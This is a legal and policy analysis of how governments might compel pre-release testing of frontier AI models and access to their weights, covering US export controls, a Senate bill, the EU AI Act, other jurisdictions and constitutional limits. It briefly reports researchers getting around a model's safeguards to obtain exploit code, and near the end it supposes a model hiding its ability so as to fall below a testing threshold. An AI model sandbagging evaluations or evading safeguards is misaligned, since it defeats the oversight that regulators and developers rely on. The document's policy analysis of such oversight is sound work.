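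The export rules broadly define a foreign person as a company organised abroad or an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Paris.

The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

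The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration said the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

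Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos without a licence to its own foreign employees and to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. It left the restrictions on Fable in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote in it that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

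Lutnick's first letter cited two powers as its legal basis. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

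The government also had to treat using a model as receiving an export. A customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubt the department already has that power.

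Commerce could respond that a model's answers reveal the model, because a rival can ask it a vast number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a stretch. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. The essay describes sanctions law as an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials".

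Weights are legally different because anyone who receives them receives the technology itself. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release under export rules. The export power therefore has its strongest legal basis for stopping weights from reaching foreigners.

A court may never settle these questions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left nothing for a judge to decide. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no other agencies had reviewed the June controls and that the law did not require them to. If he is right, one department acting alone can withdraw a model from the world market within hours.

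The government had already tested Fable before it ordered access suspended. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for thousands of hours to probe the safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers then found something the government considered serious enough to justify the order. Holding the weights would hardly have helped the government test Fable's safeguards, since many of them run outside the weights.

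The controls gave officials time and bargaining power. By 30 June Anthropic was promising earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The Commerce Department could probably go further and make a CAISI test a condition of an export licence. A large developer would find the test hard to refuse, since it has foreign customers and almost certainly employs foreign engineers.

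Even so, an export control is an indirect way to get a model tested. It cannot compel a developer to explain its model or set up an interface for officials. It also gives officials no leverage over a developer that has already published its weights, because the rules generally exclude published software. Giving weights to a federal agency in Maryland is not an export unless foreign staff or visiting experts can access them. An official could offer to relax an export restriction in exchange for a copy of the weights, but would be using a power that Congress created for another purpose.

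### The European Union's AI Act

European law gives officials a more direct route. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including American ones sold in Europe. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

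Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical records that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline.

Article 92 covers the model. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model in either of two situations, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states:

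- The information obtained under Article 91 is not enough to establish whether the developer is complying.
- The office wants to investigate systemic risks from a model in the high-risk class, in particular after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

For either purpose, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which one program uses another. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

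If the scientific panel warned that a model on sale in Europe could break into hospital networks, the AI Office could talk to the developer first and then require access to a version with its filters off. If the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission could use Article 93 to request better safeguards or to have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the Secretary of Energy under S. 2938, the Commission could therefore act on a bad result. But the Act does not make a developer wait for an official test before releasing a model for the first time.

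**Does Article 92 cover model weights?** Article 92 names source code but not weights, although other parts of the Act mention weights or parameters. The Act refers to a model's "parameters, including the weights" when it exempts some open models from paperwork. A separate annex gives bodies that certify high-risk AI systems access to trained models, "including [their] relevant parameters", but only after other reasonable means have failed. A developer could argue that if the drafters had wanted the Commission to have a general-purpose model's weights, they would have said so and set similar limits.

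The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" must cover something more than an interface. Source code without weights also reveals fairly little about what a language model can do, so it would be odd for the power to cover only the code. As with an American duty to give "access", these arguments support inspection on the developer's machines much more strongly than delivery of a copy. The Act leaves detailed arrangements for evaluations to further Commission rules, which could narrow the dispute but could not expand the power.

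The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover several points that S. 2938 leaves out. Officials may request only data that are "strictly necessary". They must protect trade secrets and source code, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and delete the data once they no longer need them. The article does not define adequate security, so the Commission would have to decide what protection frontier weights need.

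Under Article 101, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase that fine.

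No formal evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public in the first four months of enforcement. This is unsurprising because the AI Office would usually start with documents and informal talks. Developers whose models were on the European market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. The Act still covers a commercial model that might help someone build a weapon. The Commission can investigate that danger, but only as a product-safety regulator. It lacks weapons data like that held by the US Energy Department, and it has no mandate to find out what a model could do for European intelligence agencies. If it did obtain weights, Article 78's limits on the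 purposes for which they could be used would make it hard to pass them to a national intelligence service that wanted to use the model.

### Britain and China

Britain has no comparable power. Ministers have discussed binding rules for developers of the most powerful models since 2024, but Parliament has not enacted any.

UK AISI can still do substantial testing on a model that is already public. In July 2026 it and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released that month and planned to publish in full. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the results, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with safeguards disabled. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running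 code of its choice, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. The institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. Legal compulsion would have mattered if they had wanted to test the model before launch, but neither the UK nor the US could easily have compelled a company in Beijing.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers the main chatbots. The company submits its own safety assessment, information on its training data and how workers labelled it, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials also try out the service. The technical standard behind the filing calls for at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers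 to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000.

Much of this testing concerns political content, and the published requirements do not require companies to hand over the weights. But the 2023 rules also oblige companies to explain their algorithms to inspectors and give them the necessary technical and data support, which could be interpreted broadly to include examining the model's internals. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, so an agency could probably get a copy of the weights without relying on the filing rules. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their weights, which any government can download.

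### Laws in the US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none of these laws requires a developer to deliver its weights to the state.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

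New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's closely but shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. A repeat violation can cost $3 million. Under both laws, officials can learn that a company believes its model is dangerous, but they would have to take the company's tests largely on trust.

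### How a federal mandate would fit in

Congress can override state laws, a power known as preemption. It had twice declined to do so for AI when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws*. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but he can have the Justice Department challenge it in court or try to withhold federal money.

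A federal testing law could work without broadly preempting state law. If Congress did not mention state law, courts would ask whether a developer could obey both sets of rules, and whether the state's rules obstructed the federal purpose. A developer can let the NSA test its model and still report incidents to California. The rules could conflict if a state required the developer to publish a result that the NSA had classified, but California already permits redactions for national security. It also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that state officials accept as at least equivalent. Congress might reasonably bar states from demanding copies of weights, since 50 state offices would be hard to secure, while leaving their disclosure laws in place.

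Duplicate testing is a bigger problem abroad. A company launching one model worldwide could face a compulsory US test in March, an invitation from UK AISI in the same weeks, and a Commission evaluation in the autumn. Each agency might want its own interface and need the same few engineers to answer questions. The governments could agree on common test methods and share results, as CAISI and UK AISI do. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable agreements. But the US government would not share a result based on classified nuclear material, and the Commission could not simply accept an American assurance that a model was safe enough for Europeans.

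Copies of weights are harder to share than test results. S. 2938 would apply to any developer selling into the American market, so a French company could have to give its weights to the US Department of Energy. France, or the EU as a whole, could then ask why Washington should hold European models when no European agency held American ones. India or China could make the same demand of any American company that wanted to do business there. With the invented risks used earlier, a 5% yearly chance of theft from the developer and 3% from each agency, copies in five capitals would raise the total from 5% to:

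1 − 0.95 × 0.97⁵ ≈ 18.4%

The US government would presumably try to stop such transfers, and the June letter shows how fast it could act. Suppose the Commission ordered an American developer to let its experts inspect a model's weights, but the Commerce Department required a licence and had not issued one. The company could comply and risk prosecution at home, where wilful export violations carry up to 20 years in prison, or refuse and risk a fine of 3% of its turnover. Limiting the experts to an interface might not avoid the conflict either, since Lutnick's letter treated ordinary use of Fable as an export.

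Congress could reduce the danger by limiting any American mandate to supervised access on the developer's machines. Other governments might still ask for more, but they could not cite an American precedent for taking a copy, and US diplomats could offer them the same kind of access in return.

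## Would the US Constitution and trade-secret law allow the demand?

Even if a statute clearly required a developer to deliver its weights, the developer could refuse and ask a court to strike the statute down. No American court appears to have ruled on such a demand, so lawyers would have to argue from cases on other subjects, such as motels, junkyards, pesticides and raisins. Judging from those cases, Congress could probably pass a valid law requiring developers to deliver weights. S. 2938 is more open to legal challenge than it needs to be, mainly because it gives a developer no clear way to contest a request before the fines begin and sets no time limit on the ban on release.

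A developer challenging the demand would probably rely on the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, the Fifth Amendment's requirement that the government pay for property it takes, and the First Amendment's protection of speech. It could not claim the right against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has never extended that right to corporations.

### The right to object before paying a penalty

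The Fourth Amendment protects business premises and records as well as homes. Police usually need a warrant and probable cause to search them. Safety inspectors often have no reason to suspect a violation, so courts apply a looser rule when the government is only checking compliance with regulations.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles made hotels keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review an officer's demand before facing a penalty.

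A city or an agency can meet this requirement fairly easily. An official can issue a subpoena, a written demand for records, without probable cause. A review is required only if the business objects, and an administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside an agency, can conduct it. The justices pointed to a 2002 count of about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) likewise suggests that the city could replace its rule with something like a subpoena.

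Suppose the Secretary of Energy requests a model's weights under S. 2938 on 1 March, the developer refuses, and a court rules against it on 1 September. At $1 million a day, the developer could owe at least $184 million in penalties for the time it spent contesting the request. A company facing that penalty might hand over the weights even if it thought the request was unlawful. The justices objected to this kind of pressure in *Patel*.

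The government could reply that general administrative law already lets companies challenge an agency's final decision in federal court, where a judge can suspend the decision during the case. A court might also uphold the bill by ruling that no fines accrue until the review ends. Both are plausible, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

A developer that got its hearing would probably still lose a Fourth Amendment challenge. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced an agency's demand for information if the agency has the authority to make it, the demand is specific enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand for the weights of one named model, for a described test of its ability to attack networks, should meet that standard, though a demand for every model the company had ever trained might not. S. 2938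 also requires that the weights be "necessary", which the developer could still dispute.

### Could the government skip the review?

Officials can sometimes inspect a business without a warrant or a prior hearing if it belongs to a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners expect inspections. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), five plainclothes officers had walked into a Brooklyn junkyard, checked vehicle identification numbers and found stolen cars. The justices upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

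- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulations to work.
- The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners what to expect and limiting inspectors in "time, place, and scope".

In *Patel* the majority counted only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. In *Opinion analysis*, Little reads the decision as restricting the exception. But the majority also stressed that hotels, unlike the four industries, posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". That helps the government, since a frontier model may pose such a risk. *Burger* also helps, because a footnote quotes an earlier mining case in which the Court pointed out that if only old industries qualified, inspectors could never enter a nuclear power plant without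 a warrant, however carefully Congress designed the inspection programme.

The developer would answer that danger is only part of the test. Owners in a closely regulated industry lose much of their claim to privacy because pervasive rules give them reason to expect inspectors, and federal law has few rules specific to frontier models. The Supreme Court remarked in *Patel* that Los Angeles had wisely not argued that the disputed ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. One new testing statute would probably not make frontier AI closely regulated either, though a full system of licences, safety standards and regular inspections might.

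S. 2938 would also have trouble meeting two of the three conditions. Surprise mattered in *Burger* because stolen cars pass quickly through a junkyard. A developer could swap a dangerous model for a weaker one before the inspectors arrived, but an order to preserve the files would guard against that without removing the right to object. *Patel* similarly allows police who fear tampering to guard a hotel's register until the hearing. Because the Secretary could request anything necessary at any time, the bill also hardly limits officials in the way the third condition requires. The government should therefore expect to have to offer a review.

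### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Weights are intangible, but that does not rule out a claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property under the Amendment if state law treats them as property.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It had to submit such data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a pesticide for sale. Congress then let the EPA use one company's data to assess a rival's application, and release much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and the Supreme Court looked mainly at what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data, which depended on the law in force at the time.

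| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law offered at the time | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? | A comparable law on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No specific promise about safety data | No | One with no confidentiality rule, like S. 2938 |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit promise of secrecy and exclusive use for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise and the company did not get adequate compensation | One that promises secrecy, followed by a law that permits sharing |
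| After 30 September 1978 | Notice of how the EPA could use and release the data | No, if the EPA kept within those terms | One that openly allows the agency to share weights |

The government may owe developers nothing for sharing their files if it never promised to keep them secret. A developer that delivered weights under S. 2938 could point to the general federal law against leaking trade secrets, but Monsanto made that argument about its oldest data and lost. Companies asked to support a delivery bill therefore have a strong reason to insist on an express promise of secrecy that they can enforce.

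A trade secret also exists only while its owner protects it. A developer that has published its weights for download could not bring this claim, because those weights are not secret. A developer that keeps its weights private should mark them as trade secrets when it delivers them, as Monsanto had to do with the data it submitted from 1972 to 1978.

### Pesticides or raisins?

The justices treated Monsanto's submissions as voluntary. The company knew the conditions, they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and in return it could sell its products. The government could make the same argument about weights, because a developer that dislikes the terms can choose not to release its model.

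*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes that argument harder to make. To support raisin prices, the government required growers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47% in one of the years at issue. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a taking and rejected the reply that growers had accepted the terms by choosing to sell raisins. It reasoned that selling produce across state lines is not a "benefit" the government can withhold until growers give up their constitutional rights.

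To explain why Monsanto's case was different, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that raisins are a healthy snack, not a dangerous pesticide, and that the pesticide law had required information about the hazards of the very product on sale. A court would therefore have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or a raisin. The comparison with pesticides is good if the agency has evidence that models of this kind can help someone make a nerve agent. It is weaker for a statute that covers every model above a computing threshold, whatever the model can do.

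The government cannot demand a company's trade secrets on whatever terms it likes, even if the company's product is dangerous. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. Publication would have destroyed the value of the recipes, and the state had offered little protection against it. The court ruled this way even though cigarettes are hazardous and the companies could have stopped selling them in Massachusetts.

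### Is a copied file "taken"?

Unlike the raisin growers, who no longer had the raisins, a developer that delivers a copy of its weights still has the original and can go on selling access to it. The government could therefore argue that it has taken nothing.

*Monsanto* partly answers this. Monsanto also kept its data and could still use them, but the U.S. Supreme Court called that "irrelevant". A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so once others may use it, the owner has lost the property even if it still has the data.

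That reasoning fits cases where the government publishes weights or gives them to a rival developer. It fits much less well if officials keep the copy secret, test it and delete it, because no competitor gains anything. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor made a similar distinction in a partial dissent, available from the O'Connor Institute. She would have treated public disclosure of Monsanto's oldest data as a taking, but wanted a lower court to examine further what the company had expected about the agency's internal use of that data.

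The developer's best reply is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court found a taking because the state had removed the farmers' right to keep people out, even though they kept their land and could work it as before. A developer could argue that requiring it to hand over a copy of its model weights is also a taking, because it would lose its right to keep the weights from others. The case concerned land, though, and courts may not extend it to information.

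*Cedar Point* also generally allows the government to require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or registration, if the inspection relates to the danger and is roughly proportionate to it. The opinion's examples include inspections of pesticides and nuclear materials. Supervised testing on the developer's machines would fit this category well. Keeping a copy of the weights for 30 days for a classified test might also fit. Keeping one indefinitely would be much harder to defend as proportionate, particularly if the agency could have learned the same thing on site.

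Congress could also restrict the model itself instead of taking its weights. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) notes that, under *Horne*, governments can still regulate how people use their property and ban some dangerous kinds of property. A ban on selling a model that can design pathogens might cost its developer far more than lending the weights for a month, yet be less likely to count as a taking.

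### What a developer would win

A developer that proved a taking would usually get money, not its weights back. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court reversed a trial court order blocking parts of the pesticide law because the company could claim compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, which allows such claims against the federal government. In *Horne*, the Court let growers who had refused to hand over their raisins challenge the resulting fine without paying it first. A developer could also try that defence against S. 2938's daily fines.

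Compensation depends on what the owner lost, and in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) the Supreme Court accepted that it can be zero. If an agency tested a model for 30 days and deleted it without a leak, the developer might win its case but receive very little. If the agency used the model for months in place of a paid subscription, the unpaid fees would be a reasonable starting point for calculating compensation. If an official published the weights, the developer could claim billions of dollars.

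The developer would have a harder case if the weights were stolen. A loss counts as a taking only if the government intended it or if it was the natural and probable result of the government's actions, and a court might well decide that a foreign spy's break-in met neither test. The developer could sue for negligence instead, but federal law protects the government from many claims about policy judgements, which could include decisions about how much to spend on security. Under current law, the developer would probably bear most of the cost of a theft from a government building.

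### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Scher works at MIRI, and the paper favours government approval before release, so it looks for a form of licensing that would survive a constitutional challenge.

Mark and Scher begin with *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged export licensing of his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code, the version people write and read, was expression. Mark and Scher argue that training code is similar, since engineers write it, discuss it and teach it. People don't discuss individual weights, which instruct a machine and so are more like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. If this is right, S. 2938's demand for a system's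 underlying code would raise a greater free-speech problem than its demand for the weights.

*Bernstein* supports this view less than the paper suggests. The panel expressly left object code undecided, and the court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court held that a program does not lose First Amendment protection just because only a computer can carry out its instructions. It still upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the software did, not any idea it expressed.

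Mark and Scher report a broader argument from critics of regulation, who doubt that anyone can separate a language model's expressive parts from its functional ones, because its function is to produce language. With an architect's plans, by contrast, a city can regulate functional parts such as the lift shafts without touching the style. Listeners also have rights. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, notes that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda for the sake of Americans who want to read it. On that view, a model's lack of its own ideas hardly matters, because the people using it have ideas.

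The critics are persuasive about a model's answers, and Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a model. But the government might still be allowed to examine the weights that produce those answers. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* suggests that a court would apply a moderately strict test to a rule aimed at their dangerous functions. The government would have to show that the rule served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

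### Handing over weights and publishing them

A duty to give model weights to an agency does not stop anyone from speaking. Companies already have to give the government tax returns, drug-trial results and much other information they would rather keep private, and courts rarely treat these requirements as a free-speech problem.

But a demand for information can violate the First Amendment even if the information is delivered in confidence. California required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, supposedly in secret, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The state had collected far more names than its investigators used. The case protected people's freedom to support a cause without officials knowing, and model weights do not reveal who supports a cause. But a developer could still cite it against a programme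 that routinely collected every company's weights and tested only a few.

If model weights count as speech, S. 2938's ban on open-source release before compliance is probably the part of the bill most likely to fail. To a researcher who wants to publish weights, the ban looks like a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts almost never allow outright prior restraints. They are more willing to accept a licensing scheme, but Mark and Scher list four safeguards it normally needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. S. 2938 does not expressly provide any of them.

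The demand's legality also depends on what the government tests for. A court would apply its strictest standard of review if it decided that officials were restricting what a model may say. Mark and Scher think a well-drafted scheme could meet that standard, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even though the training consisted of speech and nobody had proved an attack was imminent. The precedent would help the government defend tests for weapons and cyberattack capabilities, but not a test for political slant, which would also give developers a reason to challenge the whole programme.

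### Keeping the weights secret after delivery

Once the agency has the weights, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. But another statute or a valid regulation can authorize disclosure, and under *Monsanto*, the Act does not guarantee secrecy or prevent an agency from using the data internally. A company cannot sue under the Act, though it can ask a court to stop an unlawful release before it happens.

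The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Until 2019, many courts asked whether release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Commercial information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is required.

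Closed weights should easily qualify for the exemption, because they would be trade secrets on almost any definition. The agency's own test reports are less certain to qualify, because the exemption covers information obtained from someone outside the government. A report that a model breached a practice network in 31 of 50 attempts might reveal something commercially sensitive, but the agency produced that figure itself. The agency could withhold the report if it were properly classified. Congress could also exempt the reports by statute, but the statute would have to expressly cite the relevant paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act, as Congress has required of all such exemptions enacted since 2009.

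Lawsuits could also force the agency to disclose what it holds. Someone injured in a cyberattack might sue the developer and demand the government's test records, or a defendant accused of using the model might ask for a copy to check the prosecution's evidence. Federal judges can order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, and can let an expert examine the model in a secure room without taking a copy. Special procedures protect classified material in criminal trials. But a judge has to weigh the developer's secrecy against the other side's need for evidence, so the agency cannot guarantee that nobody outside government will see the weights. The public-records exemptions do not let an agency withhold information from Congress either.

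### Clauses that would lower the legal risks

Most of these problems have fairly simple drafting answers:

- **Review before penalties.** The developer gets ten working days to object to a request before a federal judge or an administrative law judge. No fines accrue until the ruling, but the developer must preserve the files. In an emergency, officials can ask a judge for a warrant without telling the developer first.
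- **A stated purpose.** The written explanation that security rules should require before any delivery also names the model and the danger the agency will test for. This makes the request easier to enforce as a subpoena and easier to defend as a proportionate inspection.
- **An express promise of secrecy.** The agency may not publish the weights or use them to help a competitor. The statute names weights and test reports in an exemption from public-records requests, and the agency must warn the developer before producing either in a lawsuit.
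- **Compensation if secrecy is lost.** The developer can claim its losses from the government if an official discloses the weights or a thief takes them from the agency's systems, without having to prove a taking or negligence.
- **Safeguards for publication.** Any hold on release has a written standard and an end date, and the government must go to court to extend it. Mark and Scher consider due-process challenges to licensing weak, but they too advise Congress to spell out what a developer is entitled to and when.
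- **Severability.** If a court strikes down the duty to deliver weights, the duty to allow testing on the developer's machines survives.

The compensation clause would be the hardest to pass because nobody can predict how much the Treasury would owe if a frontier model were stolen. Congress could cap the payment or require the agency to buy insurance, but a cap well below the model's value would leave developers with much of the risk. An agency that had to budget for the loss would also have a reason to request fewer copies.

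## Which models should be covered, and how long should a review take?

Each test takes up an agency's staff time and may delay a launch, so a law that compels testing has to specify which models warrant it. The law can select models by the amount of computing used to train them, the size of the company, or what the models can do, but each of these criteria misses some dangerous models.

### Training compute

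S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the usual reason for counting operations: a company can estimate its computing before training starts, and few companies can afford a training run of this size. Regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but people often discover those only after training or even after release.

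The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and about 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, from 2025. The 10²⁶ threshold therefore covers Grok-3 but not GPT-4, while the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ covers both.

Engineers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold. Suppose its developer then uses 2 × 10²⁵ more operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The U.S. House of Representatives text expressly counts such later training, so the FRONTIER Act would cover the model. S. 2938 refers only to a system "trained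 using" more than 10²⁶ operations. That wording most naturally includes every round of training, but a developer could dispute this reading.

Adding up the training rounds can also make the rule too broad. If a graduate student downloads an open model that already exceeds the threshold and fine-tunes it for an afternoon, the new version's total also exceeds the threshold. Read literally, the House text could make the student a frontier developer.

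A developer could stay under the computing limit by distilling a large model into a small one. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the limit. Neither bill clearly counts the computing used to train the large model toward the small one's total, although the small model might gain much of the large one's skill at a narrow task such as finding software flaws.

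Better training methods would have a similar effect. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. Officials would then want to lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would only let them raise it, even though it requires them to consider advances in efficiency. Under S. 2938, any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. Meanwhile, the largest models keep growing. Belfield cites a projection that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will be possible by 2030. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be tiny by comparison, and testing it might be a waste of time. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models that were trained efficiently while still covering models that may not be worth testing.

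### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act also uses revenue and spending to decide how much a frontier developer has to do. The totals include affiliated companies and are recalculated at the start of each month. Accountants can produce these figures, and a company can anticipate when it will reach a threshold.

But these requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds. A start-up that had raised and spent $12 billion on its first model, but had not yet sold anything, would easily exceed the spending thresholds but not the revenue ones, so it would need neither a licensed evaluator nor an annual audit. A laboratory that gave its models away could avoid both requirements for the same reason.

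One reason to go easy on small companies is Khan's warning that compulsory audits and evaluations, as OpenAI proposed them, would act as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Exempting companies with low revenue would remove that barrier, but low revenue doesn't show that a start-up's model is any safer than a large company's. Revenue seems a better basis for deciding who pays for a test than for deciding whether to test a model.

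### Measured capability

The June executive order's classified test of hacking ability is harder to evade than a compute limit. Distilling a model into a smaller one doesn't evade the test if the smaller version can still break into networks, and developers can't train a model on the test questions because they haven't seen them.

The drawback is that developers can't tell whether their models are covered. In the 32-step attack that British and American testers ran in July, a threshold at step 20 would have covered the leading American models but not China's Kimi K3. Suppose a developer runs its own version of the exercise and its model averages 19 steps. The developer doesn't know the threshold, and government testers with better tools might get an average of 21. A careful company would have to ask about every model, and a company that didn't ask could claim it hadn't known it needed to.

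Officials also have to test a model before they know whether the law entitles them to test it. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but a mandate needs an earlier duty that applies regardless of the score. The first test is not always quick either. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that getting a model's best performance takes experiments with the software around it, and that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether a bad question caused a failure. A model that hides its ability would also score below the threshold and fall outside the scheme.

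The measures work better together. Congress could require developers to notify the agency of any model trained with more than a fairly low amount of compute, perhaps 10²⁵ operations. The agency would have five working days to screen it, and only models that did well on dangerous tasks would go to a full review. Officials could also call in a smaller model if they explained in writing why they thought it was dangerous, which would cover some distilled models. The agency should publish at least a rough guide to its threshold for a full review so that companies can plan.

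### Four hard cases

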